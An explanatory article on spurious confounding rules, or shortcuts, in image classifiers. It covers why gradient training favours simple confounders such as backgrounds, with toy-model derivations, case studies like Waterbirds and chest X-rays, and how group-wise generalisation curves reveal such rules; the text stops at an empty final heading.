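# Spurious confounding rules in image classifiers and whether human feedback removes them

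## What is a confounding rule in an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "landbird" or "waterbird". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long series of calculations whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure sets the parameters from examples, without anyone writing down a rule for telling the classes apart, so the resulting rule may differ from the one the builders intended. A confounding rule, or shortcut, predicts the class from something that merely accompanies it in the examples, such as the water behind a waterbird.

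### Training and held-out images

The examples form the training set, a collection of images with their correct labels. For each image the classifier outputs a probability for every class, and a formula called the loss turns that output into a penalty. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label: a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. Standard training, also known as empirical risk minimisation, adjusts the parameters θ to make the average penalty over the n training images small:

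average loss = (1/n) × [ℓ(θ; x₁, y₁) + … + ℓ(θ; xₙ, yₙ)]

Here x is an image, y is its label and ℓ is the loss. The formula has no term for which part of the image the classifier should use, so two classifiers that output the same probabilities have the same loss, even if one relies on the bird and the other on the pond.

A large network can memorise its training images, so it can have a low training loss and still misclassify new ones. Builders therefore hold back some labelled images and test the classifier on those. They usually split one collection at random, so the held-out images come from the same source as the training images, with the same cameras, places and quirks of collection. Statisticians call such data i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". Out-of-distribution data were collected under different conditions, for example at another hospital.

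*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives a small example of a confounding rule. Its training images showed either a star, always at the top right or bottom left, or a moon, always at the top left or bottom right. A simple neural network easily classified new images of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when position was no longer tied to shape. At least three rules fit the original images: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on more images from the same source could not have shown which rule the network had learned.

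### Core features, confounders and groups

Researchers use several names for this problem, often loosely. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) proposes a formal definition to connect them. It starts from a set of features F, which may be raw pixels or higher-level attributes such as wing colour. The task is to predict a target feature, here the class, from some input features, and it is meant to be solved using a subset of those inputs, F_relevant. A function c(f_i, f_j) measures from 0 to 1 how strongly two features correlate. If f_i lies outside F_relevant and f_j is the target, their correlation is spurious, even when it equals 1. A shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation.

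The core feature is the one that defines the class, and a confounder is a feature that accompanies the class without making the image a member of it. For the birds, the core feature is the bird's appearance and the confounder is the background. This division depends on the task. If someone wanted to sort the same photographs by habitat, the background would be the core feature and the bird would be the confounder, and the pixels alone don't determine which task is the right one.

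Steinmann and colleagues also separate spurious correlations by origin. Some exist in the world. Waterbirds do spend more time near water, for example, so that correlation would appear in any representative sample. Others result from how the data was collected, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. In causal statistics, a confounder is a common cause of two things, and they prefer to reserve the word for that meaning. But much of the machine-learning literature uses it for the misleading image feature itself, which is the relevant sense for image classifiers.

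A group is the set of images that share a class and a confounder value, so two classes and two backgrounds give four groups. In a conflicting image, such as a waterbird on land, the confounder indicates one class and the core feature indicates the other. Conflicting images are usually scarce in the training set, and the groups that contain them are called minority groups.

### A worked example

Suppose a collection of images is 49 per cent waterbirds on water, 49 per cent landbirds on land, 1 per cent waterbirds on land and 1 per cent landbirds on water. A rule that uses only the background, labelling birds on water as waterbirds and birds on land as landbirds, gets every image in the two large groups right and every image in the two small groups wrong. It scores 98 per cent on held-out images from the same source, but only 50 per cent, the same as tossing a coin, on a balanced test set where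 each group supplies a quarter of the images.

Compare an honest but imperfect rule that uses only the bird and is right 95 per cent of the time in every group.

| Rule | Same-source held-out images | Balanced test set | Conflicting images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 98% | 50% | 0% |
| Bird only, with some errors | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Anyone choosing between the two on same-source data would pick the wrong one. In general, a background-only rule scores 100 per cent minus the share of conflicting images in the test set, so its accuracy depends on the mix of images in that set.

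Two other measures avoid this. Average group accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on the four groups, regardless of group size. For the background rule, it is (100 + 0 + 0 + 100) / 4 = 50 per cent. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four accuracies, here 0 per cent. To compute either measure, someone has to know the confounder and label the images by it.

Real networks can produce accuracies very close to these calculated values. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used the same 49/1/1/49 split on synthetic images of a small square against a plain background. The square's brightness defined the class, and the background's brightness was the confounder. After standard training on 800 images, their network scored 97.5 per cent on held-out images from the same source, 51.1 per cent on a balanced test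 set and 1.8 per cent on its worst group.

In most cases, the classifier relies only partly on the confounder. Delzer and Bender measured a worst-group accuracy of 38.2 per cent under the same split when the class was blond hair and the confounder was gender, which is harder to extract than brightness. The bird example comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), who pasted photographs of birds onto land and water backgrounds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Only 56 of their 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. Standard training gave 97.3 per cent average accuracy on test images and 60.0 per cent on the worst group. The network must have used the bird to some extent, because a rule based only on the background would have scored zero on its worst group.

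### Overfitting and label noise

Geirhos and colleagues distinguish confounding rules from ordinary overfitting by the tests they pass. An overfitting rule works on the training images but fails on held-out images from the same source, while a confounding rule works on both and fails when the source changes. A random held-out set, the usual safeguard against overfitting, therefore does not protect against confounding rules.

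A network can both follow a confounding rule and overfit. In the experiment with the squares, training accuracy was 100 per cent in every group, although a background-only rule would have misclassified all 16 conflicting training images. Delzer and Bender attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the network fitted those few exceptions individually and what it learned from them did not carry over to new conflicting images.

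Label noise means incorrect labels, such as "waterbird" on an image of a landbird, whereas a conflicting image is labelled correctly. The two are easy to confuse because a waterbird on land and a mislabelled landbird on land are both rare exceptions to the background rule. A person who cleaned a dataset by deleting every image whose label differed from a classifier's prediction could delete the best evidence against the confounding rule.

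Label noise also affects test scores differently from a confounding rule, which normally makes a model do worse on outside data than on its own held-out data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) note in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* that a model trained on noisy labels might well do better on the outside data, if a physician had picked and labelled clear cases for that set.

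### Clever Hans and the tank detector

The nickname "Clever Hans" comes from a horse that the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited around Germany in the early 1900s, claiming it could do arithmetic and tap out the answers with a hoof. A commission of thirteen people examined Hans in 1904 and found no trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested him using blinders and questioners who did not know the answer. Hans got 50 of 56 questions right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. Questioners unknowingly tensed as the taps neared the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it, and he stopped tapping at that cue. More questions from a visible questioner who knew the answers would not have revealed this, just as testing a classifier on more images from the same source does not reveal a confounding rule.

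A second story is at least as popular but probably untrue. In the usual telling, the US Army trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks, and it passed a test on held-out photographs but failed on a fresh batch. Somebody then noticed that all the tank pictures were from cloudy days and all the ones without tanks were from sunny days. The essayist Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected many versions and found no primary source for any of them. The versions differ on the decade, the army, the kind of tank and which pictures were sunny. The earliest printed version that Gwern found dates from 1992.

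The tank story likely began with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. He recalled suggesting, from the audience at a talk in the early 1960s, that a network had only separated bright pictures from dim ones. Researchers at the time were in fact trying to detect tanks in aerial photographs. Laveen Kanal, who worked on this research, remembered it working well enough for the Army to classify the final reports.

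Gwern also thinks the legend exaggerates the danger. Modern networks usually start from parameters already trained on a large and varied set of photographs (pretraining), and builders often add brightened and darkened copies of the training images. Both practices make it hard for a network to learn a rule based on overall brightness. This argument seems right about brightness but is less reassuring about other confounders, because both documented cases below involve pretrained networks.

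### Horse photographs and chest X-rays

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small image patches statistically, and the other was a pretrained neural network. Both had excellent test accuracy. The researchers then computed attribution maps, which show how much each region of an image contributed to a prediction. On some horse photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's map concentrated on the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse images carry a source tag there, a link no one had noticed before.

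The maps alone were only suggestive evidence, so the researchers tested the tag's effect by editing images. Cutting out the tag considerably weakened the "horse" answer, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Most horse photographs lack a tag, and the classifier also relied on other features, with some clusters of maps centred on the horse and rider and others on wooden hurdles.

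Removing the tag hardly changed the neural network's output, so a confounder in the training images does not guarantee a confounding rule. But the same network had a different confounding rule. It accepted only square images, so software had to pad the borders, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2 per cent of the NIH ones. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a random image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random image without it (0.5 is guessing). A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images reached 0.931 on held-out images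 from the two hospitals combined, but 0.815 on the Indiana images. Ranking the combined images by hospital alone gave 0.861. Within a single hospital, where knowing the hospital cannot help rank the images, the network reached only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

A controlled experiment strengthens the causal claim. The team drew training cohorts with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent, and varied the share of pneumonia cases that came from each hospital.

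| Pneumonia rate in training | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The Indiana figures are imprecise because that set had only 39 pneumonia cases, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is far larger than chance would explain.

Accounts of this study often mention a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The evidence for the token comes from a separate network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital, which was correct for over 99.9 per cent of NIH and Mount Sinai images. Its maps highlighted the token, but most regions of an X-ray were enough on their own to identify the NIH, so blacking out the token would probably not have removed the confounder.

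Zech and colleagues also describe a possible confounding rule that testing at other hospitals could miss. Chest tubes treat a collapsed lung, so they often appear in X-rays with that label. A classifier could learn to detect the tube, and if doctors everywhere insert tubes, the rule would keep working at other hospitals. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by its failure under changed conditions, so under their definition the rule might be mistaken for the intended one for a long time. Under Steinmann and colleagues' definition, it is a shortcut from the start. The classifier would miss patients whose collapsed lung has not yet been treated.

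## Why does training favour the confounding rule?

Training tends to find the confounding rule when the confounder is easier to extract from the image than the core feature. This is an instance of simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient-based training to reach simple functions first among those that fit the training data. Researchers disagree about what makes a rule "simple". The term can mean that the rule relies on a stronger signal in the input, depends on fewer inputs, or takes fewer examples to learn. A rule based on the water behind a bird is plausibly simple in all three senses, since the water fills much of the picture and looks similar across photographs.

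The same bias also does useful work. It steers networks away from memorising noise, which helps them classify new images from the same source.

### A model with two weights

A very small classifier is enough to show the mechanism. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and reduce each training image to two numbers: a core input equal to y and a confounder input equal to 3y. Either number gives the class perfectly, but the confounder is three times as large. The model has one weight for each input:

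score = w_c × (core input) + w_s × (confounder input)

The model predicts class +1 when the score is positive. The margin is y times the score, so it is positive when the model is right. On these training images, the margin equals w_c + 3w_s. The loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)), which is cross-entropy for two classes.

Gradient descent lowers the loss by changing each weight a little at a time. Differentiating the loss gives the size of each step:

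change in w_c = η × g × 1

change in w_s = η × g × 3

where g = 1 / (1 + e^margin) and η is the learning rate, a small constant. Both weights start at zero, and every step adds three times as much to w_s as to w_c. After any number of steps the weights are therefore k and 3k for some positive k.

The margin on a training image is then k + 9k = 10k. In a conflicting image the core input is y and the confounder input is −3y, so the margin is k − 9k = −8k. The model misclassifies every conflicting image, and longer training increases its confidence in the wrong label. The confounder input is three times as large as the core input but has nine times the influence on the margin, because training also gives it a weight three times as large. A model with w_s = 0 and a large w_c would fit the training images just as well, but gradient descent from zero does not reach it.

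The core weight stays small because the factor g shrinks as the margin grows. The factor starts at 1/2 and falls to 0.01 when the margin reaches about 4.6, at which point w_c is only 0.46. With the core input alone, w_c would have had to reach 4.6 before g fell that far. The confounder has removed most of the error that would otherwise have trained the core weight.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation". In one experiment, the researchers brightened photographs of dogs and darkened photographs of cats, and the trained network classified the animals by brightness alone. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives an example in which a network with 500 hidden units classifies points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, the network used both coordinates. After the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line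 could separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate.

### Adding some conflicting images

Now suppose that some training images are conflicting and the rest are aligned, and let α be the aligned share. Aligned images increase w_s and conflicting images decrease it, so the first step in w_s is proportional to 3(2α − 1) instead of 3. After that step, the margin on a conflicting image is proportional to 1 − 9(2α − 1), which is negative whenever α is above 5/9, or about 56 per cent. The model can therefore misclassify conflicting images after the first step even if the confounder predicts the label only slightly better than chance.

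The conflicting images matter more later in training. The model gets them wrong, so their g stays large while g on the aligned images shrinks. Once the effects of the two kinds of image on w_s balance, w_s stops growing. Both kinds still increase w_c, which in this toy model eventually becomes large enough to classify the conflicting images correctly.

The wait can be long. Suppose the model has fitted the confounder as well as it can while w_c is still close to zero. Then g is 1 − α on aligned images and α on conflicting ones, which averages to 2α(1 − α). Without any correlation the average would be 1/2. The confounder has therefore multiplied the core weight's gradient by 4α(1 − α):

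| Share of aligned images, α | Core gradient relative to no correlation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.19 |
| 99% | 0.04 |

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, derive the same factor for a two-layer network. They assume that one part of the network has already fitted the confounder optimally and that the rest still outputs roughly zero.

### How complexity and correlation slow the core feature

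Qiu and colleagues also measured the delay. They replaced images with strings of +1s and −1s, which let them set the difficulty of each feature exactly. Each feature was a parity, the product of a chosen set of entries, and a parity of more entries is harder to learn. The core parity always determined the label, and a parity of fewer entries served as the confounder. They trained a network of 100 hidden units on an unlimited supply of fresh examples and counted the passes it needed to learn the core feature almost fully.

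Simpler confounders generally caused longer delays, but even a confounder nearly as complex as the core feature slowed learning. Correlation strength made little difference to training time up to a threshold, above which training time rose steeply. The factor 4α(1 − α) has a similar shape, since it is still 0.96 when α is 60 per cent. Qiu and colleagues suggest two further causes. The confounder's gradient may exceed the core feature's only above a certain correlation, and neurons that have learned a strong confounder may be hard to retrain.

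Even when 99 per cent of examples were aligned, the network eventually fitted the core feature perfectly, though it also retained the confounder. That result depends on an unlimited supply of examples. On datasets of limited size, slower learning of the core feature was associated with worse final performance.

For parities, the theory also explains why the network learns the confounder first. At the start of training, each extra entry in a parity weakens its gradient by a factor of roughly the square root of the total number of inputs, or about ten for 100 inputs. The proof that the network then learns the confounder assumes that the layers train one after the other, which is not how people normally train networks.

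The order of learning is less clear for other features. Qiu and colleagues tested "staircase" functions, whose easy parts help a network learn the harder ones, as visual features arguably do. The network learned the confounder and the core feature at the same time, to different degrees. Some methods look for conflicting images by stopping training early, when the network has supposedly learned only the confounder. These methods worked poorly on staircase functions.

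### Theorems about the start of training

*Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) proves a sharper result for a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters to every patch of an image. The artificial images have three patches in any order: one with the core feature at strength β_c, one with the confounder at strength β_s, and one with random noise. The network has a single layer of filters, cubes each filter's response and adds up the results. It is trained by ordinary gradient descent from small random weights.

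Let x be how closely a filter matches a feature. Early in training, each step changes it by roughly

x → x + η × A × x²

A is at least about β_s³(2α − 1) for the confounder and at most about β_c³ for the core feature. Because growth depends on the square of x, a moderate difference in A becomes a very large difference in x. The toy model has strengths of 1 and 3, with 95 per cent of images aligned. If the starting values are equal and we treat the steps as continuous, the core match has grown by only about 4 per cent when the confounder match starts to grow very rapidly.

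By the theorem, if β_c³ is smaller than β_s³(2α − 1), the network soon learns the confounder, while its match with the core feature stays near the random initial value. The network then predicts whichever class the confounder indicates, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. If the core feature is stronger, the network learns it instead, even from very unbalanced data. Deng and colleagues tested both cases on artificial data with 98 per cent of images aligned. Worst-group accuracy was 0.00 per cent in the first case, and the network learned the core feature in the second.

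The theorem covers only the period until the network has learned the confounder, so it does not rule out a later recovery. The effect is also weaker with photographs than the theorem predicts. When the same team applied standard training to Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds, worst-group accuracy was 70.0 per cent.

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) use a different method to derive a similar condition. They study an infinitely wide network, whose training follows much simpler equations than a finite network's. They assume that its initial outputs average zero, that separate sets of parameters handle the core feature and the confounder, and that each feature is equally strong in every image. Under these assumptions, the core part starts learning at speed β_c/2 and the confounder part at speed β_s(2α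 − 1)/2.

If the confounder part is faster, the loss on conflicting images rises at the start of training while the loss on aligned images falls. Both begin at log 2 (about 0.69), the loss of a coin-toss guess. The two-weight model is a special case in which strength corresponds to the square of the input's size, so the strengths are 1 and 9, and the condition again gives a threshold of 5/9. The theorem guarantees the rise only for some initial period, which could be short.

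Fazla and Hashemi then let the strengths vary between images. In this version, the loss on a conflicting image rises only if that image's confounder is strong enough relative to its core feature. That could explain why a network learns some waterbirds on land early and others late or never. They also trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds and tested it on backgrounds and birds separately. Its outputs settled much sooner for the backgrounds than for the birds.

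### Following the whole of training

Neither theorem settles whether the core feature catches up with the confounder. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows a two-layer network throughout training, without assuming that it splits into parts or trains one layer at a time. Each example is a string of d entries, all +1 or −1. The class depends on whether the first two entries differ (the XOR function), and the confounder is the third entry. The core feature is harder to find because neither of the first two entries on its own gives any information about the class.

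At first, the core feature and the confounder grow at similar percentage rates, but the confounder has a head start that increases with d. The core feature grows slowly at this stage, but nothing is suppressing its growth yet. Once the network classifies the aligned examples with large margins, the gradient shrinks, as in the toy model, and the core feature almost stops growing. As d increases, accuracy approaches 100 per cent on aligned examples and zero on conflicting ones. This happens even when there are enough training examples for the network to learn XOR without the confounder.

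The proof requires the share of conflicting examples to shrink towards zero as d grows. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar give simulations and a simplified calculation for one neuron. In the simulations, some neurons learned XOR later in training if the share was large enough. In the calculation, with an initial core weight of 0.01, the core feature overtakes the confounder after about 13 units of training time if 10 per cent of examples conflict, 59 units at 1 per cent and 404 at 0.1 per cent. These figures are a better guide to the trend than to actual training times, since a simulated network with ten neurons and 10 per cent conflicting examples still strongly suppressed the core feature.

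### The amount of data and the training method

More data can also change which rule a network learns. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels:

total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × extra bits per label

N is the number of training images, and the extra bits are those needed to correct the rule's errors. Suppose a background rule takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.3 extra bits per label, while a bird rule takes 1,000 bits and needs no extra bits. The background rule gives the shorter total description below 3,000 images, and the bird rule does above that. But if no training images conflicted with the background rule, it would need no extra bits either, and its total would stay shorter however much similar data were added.

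The team tested this theory by training networks to tell small handwritten digits from large ones, with the digit's colour as the confounder. They estimated the complexity of each rule from how much data a network needed to learn it. Across their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The theory predicts a sudden switch, partly because it only considers rules that use one feature at a time, but the networks switched gradually.

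Marty and colleagues found the opposite effect in a second set of experiments, where the confounder was a large collection of watermark patterns that predicted the label well but took many examples to learn. Networks relied on the digit's shape at intermediate amounts of data and switched to the watermarks when they had more. So collecting more images from the same source helps when the confounder is simple and predicts the label less well than the core feature, but can do harm when the confounder is complex and predicts the label better.

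The preference also depends on the optimiser, the procedure that uses gradients to update the parameters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent, the usual optimiser, which takes steps on small random batches, with Muon, a newer one. The confounder was a single pixel added to images of digits. Stochastic gradient descent did better than Muon when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature and simplicity bias favoured it. Muon, which learned both features at once, did better when the pixel was bright.

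### Memorising the exceptions

Large networks often fit the conflicting training images too, as in Delzer and Bender's experiment with the squares. They can because every photograph contains details that no other photograph shares, such as an exact arrangement of leaves. If the two-weight model had an extra input for each image's unique details, only that image would train the corresponding weight, which could grow until the model got the image right. That weight would not help the model classify a new photograph of a waterbird on land.

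*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) uses simulations to study why networks with more parameters than they need end up with this combination. A network can fit every training image either by using the confounder and memorising the images that conflict with it, or by using the core feature and memorising the images in which that feature is too noisy to read correctly. Training favours whichever option leaves fewer images to memorise. Waterbirds has 240 conflicting images among 4,795, so on this argument training favours the background if the bird is hard to read in more than about 5 per cent of the images. The argument assumes that both features are equally easy to learn, so it gives a reason for the confounding rule that is separate from simplicity bias.

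Memorisation also removes the remaining pressure to learn the core feature. In the two-weight model, the conflicting images supply much of the gradient late in training, but only while the model gets them wrong. Once a network has memorised them, their loss is close to zero, so they no longer push the network away from the confounding rule.

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports evidence of this division inside trained networks. When the researchers altered neurons that were critical to the minority groups, accuracy on those groups fell substantially, while accuracy on the majority groups hardly changed. The network evidently used partly separate neurons for the minority groups.

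### Does large-scale pretraining end the preference?

Pretraining could help. In Marty and colleagues' terms, a rule based on birds takes fewer extra bits to describe if the network has already seen many birds, so the network should switch to the core feature with less data. But pretraining can also make backgrounds easier to recognise. The network with 70.0 per cent worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was a pretrained ResNet-50. Deng and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of only 45.0 per cent on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits where the task was to recognise blond hair and gender was the confounder.

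Pretrained language models show a similar preference. In 2026 experiments on text, when two features were perfectly correlated, a single "feature strength" score for each correctly predicted which one a fine-tuned model would follow in 92.4 per cent of pairs.

Pretraining data also contain confounders, some of them invisible to people. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (August 2026) studied the faint traces that cameras and image processing leave in pixels. They examined vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. Photographs of football, for instance, tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, so a trace of the lens carries some information about the subject.

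To test whether such correlations cause the sensitivity, the team recompressed ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using 22 combinations of JPEG settings. They assigned one combination to each class and varied the share of the class's images that received it. Networks trained on more strongly correlated versions became more sensitive to compression. Strong correlations lowered accuracy on the original test images, while weak ones had no noticeable effect. Accuracy rose when the test images had the same correlation as the training images, as expected if the networks had learned a confounding rule.

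The result extended to learning from captions. Stojnić and colleagues drew three sets of 6.4 million captioned images from the web collection Re-LAION-2B, with weaker, natural and stronger correlations between camera settings and subject. The encoder trained on the strongest correlations was the most easily misled by camera traces and the worst at recognising subjects. Scale alone therefore does not remove the preference. The natural correlations in ImageNet had only a mild effect, however. A network trained on the original photographs still separated the classes reasonably well and discarded much of the compression information in its deeper layers.

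An encoder's sensitivity to these traces depends partly on what it learns to predict. The DINO family of encoders, which trains without labels or captions by matching different views of the same image, is less sensitive. It still has some sensitivity, since two views of one photograph come from the same camera. Random colour changes, blurring and conversion to greyscale during training also reduced the sensitivity of a ResNet-50, and its accuracy on a test set of sketches rose from 26.4 to 30.0 per cent. Some of that gain may have come from training on greyscale images, which look more like sketches than colour photographs do.

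## How do confounding rules show up in generalisation curves?

A generalisation curve plots a classifier's performance on images outside its training set against another variable, such as training time or the strength of the link between confounder and class. The test images can be familiar, meaning held out from the same source as the training images, or shifted, meaning drawn from a source where the confounder relates differently to the class. A confounding rule improves performance on familiar images but can greatly reduce it on shifted ones, so whether a curve reveals the rule depends largely on which images are used.

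### Accuracy by training epoch

After each epoch, or full pass through the training images, developers usually measure accuracy on those images and on a validation set of held-out images, which they use to choose settings and decide when to stop training. In ordinary overfitting, the training curve keeps rising while the validation curve levels off or falls. A confounding rule may not produce this gap if the validation images contain the same confounder as the training images.

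Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, made the failure visible by reversing the confounder. They trained an 18-layer network, ResNet-18, to tell images with one cross from images with two. The crosses could appear anywhere, but each training image also contained a small box, in the bottom left corner if there was one cross and in the bottom right if there were two. In the validation and test images, the box swapped sides. They trained the network on 500 images for 100 epochs and averaged the curves over ten random starts.

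Under standard training, the validation AUC quickly fell to about 0, even with the best settings a search had found. An AUC of 0 means the network ranked practically every one-cross image below every two-cross image. A network that had learned nothing would have stayed near 0.5, so a score of 0 is strong evidence that this one had learned to classify images by the side of the box and did so consistently. Longer training would probably not have helped, because no training image contradicted that rule.

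The same team's experiments with chest X-rays gave less extreme results. One task was to detect an enlarged heart, and 90 per cent of the healthy training images came from one collection while 90 per cent of the sick ones came from another. The other was to detect pneumonia, and the confounder was the view (whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back or back to front). In both cases, the validation and test images reversed the link between the confounder and the diagnosis.

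| Task and confounder | Test AUC, no link in training | Test AUC, 90% link, reversed at test |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, source of image | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Pneumonia, view | 0.76 | 0.20 |

A rule that used only the confounder would score 0.10 on the reversed images, where 10 per cent of each class still follow the training pattern. The rule ranks a sick and a healthy image correctly only when both follow that pattern, and it ties them when just one does. With ties counting half, the AUC is 0.1 × 0.1 + ½ × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.10. The pneumonia network scored close to that. The heart network scored well above chance, and someone who had not seen the 0.93 could have taken it for an ordinary mediocre classifier. Both reversed scores come from the epoch that did best on reversed validation images, and a builder who did not suspect the confounder would not have had those images.

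### The same curve split by group

Plotting accuracy separately for each group shows a confounding rule without reversing the confounder. When conflicting images are scarce, accuracy on the aligned groups typically rises within the first few epochs while accuracy on the minority groups stays low. The minority curves often catch up later on training images, because the network memorises the exceptions, but they may never catch up on held-out images. Group curves on training images are therefore most informative early in training.

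Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, used this early period to find the minority groups. They proved that, at the start of training, a wide two-layer network behaves almost like a linear model, and that each feature's contribution to the output grows in proportion to the number of steps:

core contribution ∝ β_c² × (share of images in the class)

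confounder contribution ∝ β_s² × (share with this confounder in the class − share with it in the other class)

Here β_c and β_s are the strengths of the core feature and the confounder. With strengths of 1 and 3 and the 49/1/1/49 split, the core feature contributes 1 × 0.50 = 0.50 towards the right class, and the confounder contributes 9 × 0.48 = 4.32 towards whichever class it usually accompanies. An aligned image has an output of 4.82 in favour of its own class, and a conflicting image has −3.82. Random variation between images spreads the outputs around these two values, but within a class they still form two clumps.

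A second theorem limits how much the core feature can contribute to the output when this linear phase has converged. The limit depends on each feature's noise-to-signal ratio, which is how much the feature varies divided by its strength. For images in the majority group, the core feature contributes at most about √2 times the confounder's ratio divided by the core feature's ratio. If the background's ratio is a tenth of the bird's, the bird contributes at most about 0.14 to an output whose target is 1.

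Yang and colleagues' method, SPARE, trains a network for an epoch or two, clusters the images of each class by the network's output, and then does a training run that draws more often from the small clusters. Worst-group accuracy rose from 62.6 to 91.6 per cent on Waterbirds and from 47.7 to 90.3 per cent on the CelebA hair-colour task. Training used no group labels, but the team chose the epoch for clustering by checking the clusters against group labels on a validation set. Their theory narrows that choice to the first epochs, whereas they report that earlier methods search anywhere from epoch 1 to epoch 60.

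They also tried the method on Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in nine broad classes with no known confounder. This time they had no group labels, and they inspected the clusters directly at epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8. At epoch 8, one cluster of insect photographs was full of green leaves, and the network was mistaking many frogs for insects. The researchers then labelled the backgrounds by hand to measure the effect. Retraining with the clusters raised accuracy on the minority group of frogs from 80.8 to 92.3 per cent and lowered average accuracy from 96.0 to 95.4 per cent. All the frog percentages they report are multiples of 1/26, which suggests that the group was very small. If it held 26 images, the improvement is three more photographs classified correctly.

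Early clustering assumes that the network learns the confounder first, which is not true of Qiu and colleagues' staircase functions. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, instead looks for the minority groups at the end of training. By then the network fits nearly every training image, so the loss no longer separates the groups. But the network has fitted each exception individually rather than with the rule it shares across the aligned images, and these individual fits are fragile. Applying the same small disturbance to every input therefore changes the network's prediction far more often on the exceptions. The test needs two passes through the network per image and no group labels. Rebalancing Waterbirds with the images identified this way raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3 to 80.8 per cent, compared with 85.8 per cent using the true group labels.

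Standard training on Waterbirds gave a worst-group accuracy of 57.3 per cent for Kumar, 60.0 for Sagawa and colleagues, 62.6 for Yang and colleagues and 70.0 for Deng and colleagues. Differences in settings and stopping times can evidently move this baseline by more than ten points, so a reported gain means little unless the same team measured both the baseline and the improved accuracy.

### Accuracy against the strength of the correlation

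Researchers produce another kind of curve by training a new classifier at each of several correlation strengths. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a simulated example in which shape determines the class and colour agrees with it with probability p. As p rose from 0.5 to 0.98, training accuracy climbed towards 99 per cent, while accuracy on images with the colour link reversed fell to 14 per cent. A classifier restricted to shape stayed near 85 per cent on both. At p = 0.98, the confounded classifier was therefore about 14 points more accurate than the shape-only classifier on training data, but about 70 points less accurate on reversed images.

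Part of that fall comes from the test set. Colour agreed with the class with probability 1 − p in the reversed images, so changing p changed the test set as well as the training set. The same colour-only rule would score 40 per cent at p = 0.6 and 2 per cent at p = 0.98. The observed 14 per cent therefore implies some use of shape. Keeping the test set fixed avoids this problem. The two X-ray cohorts of Zech and colleagues are in effect two points on such a curve, since the Indiana test images were the same for both.

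The horizontal axis can also show how many conflicting images the training set contains. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) did this for two vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. The researchers fine-tuned the models on a mixture of ordinary images and images whose confounders had misled models before, varying the share of misleading images from 0 to 100 per cent. They then tested the models on kinds of confounder absent from the fine-tuning data. As the share rose, accuracy on misleading images increased but accuracy on ordinary images fell, so a graph of the misleading images alone would have made the problem look solved. The researchers suspect that the models may have learned new shortcuts.

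### Familiar accuracy against shifted accuracy

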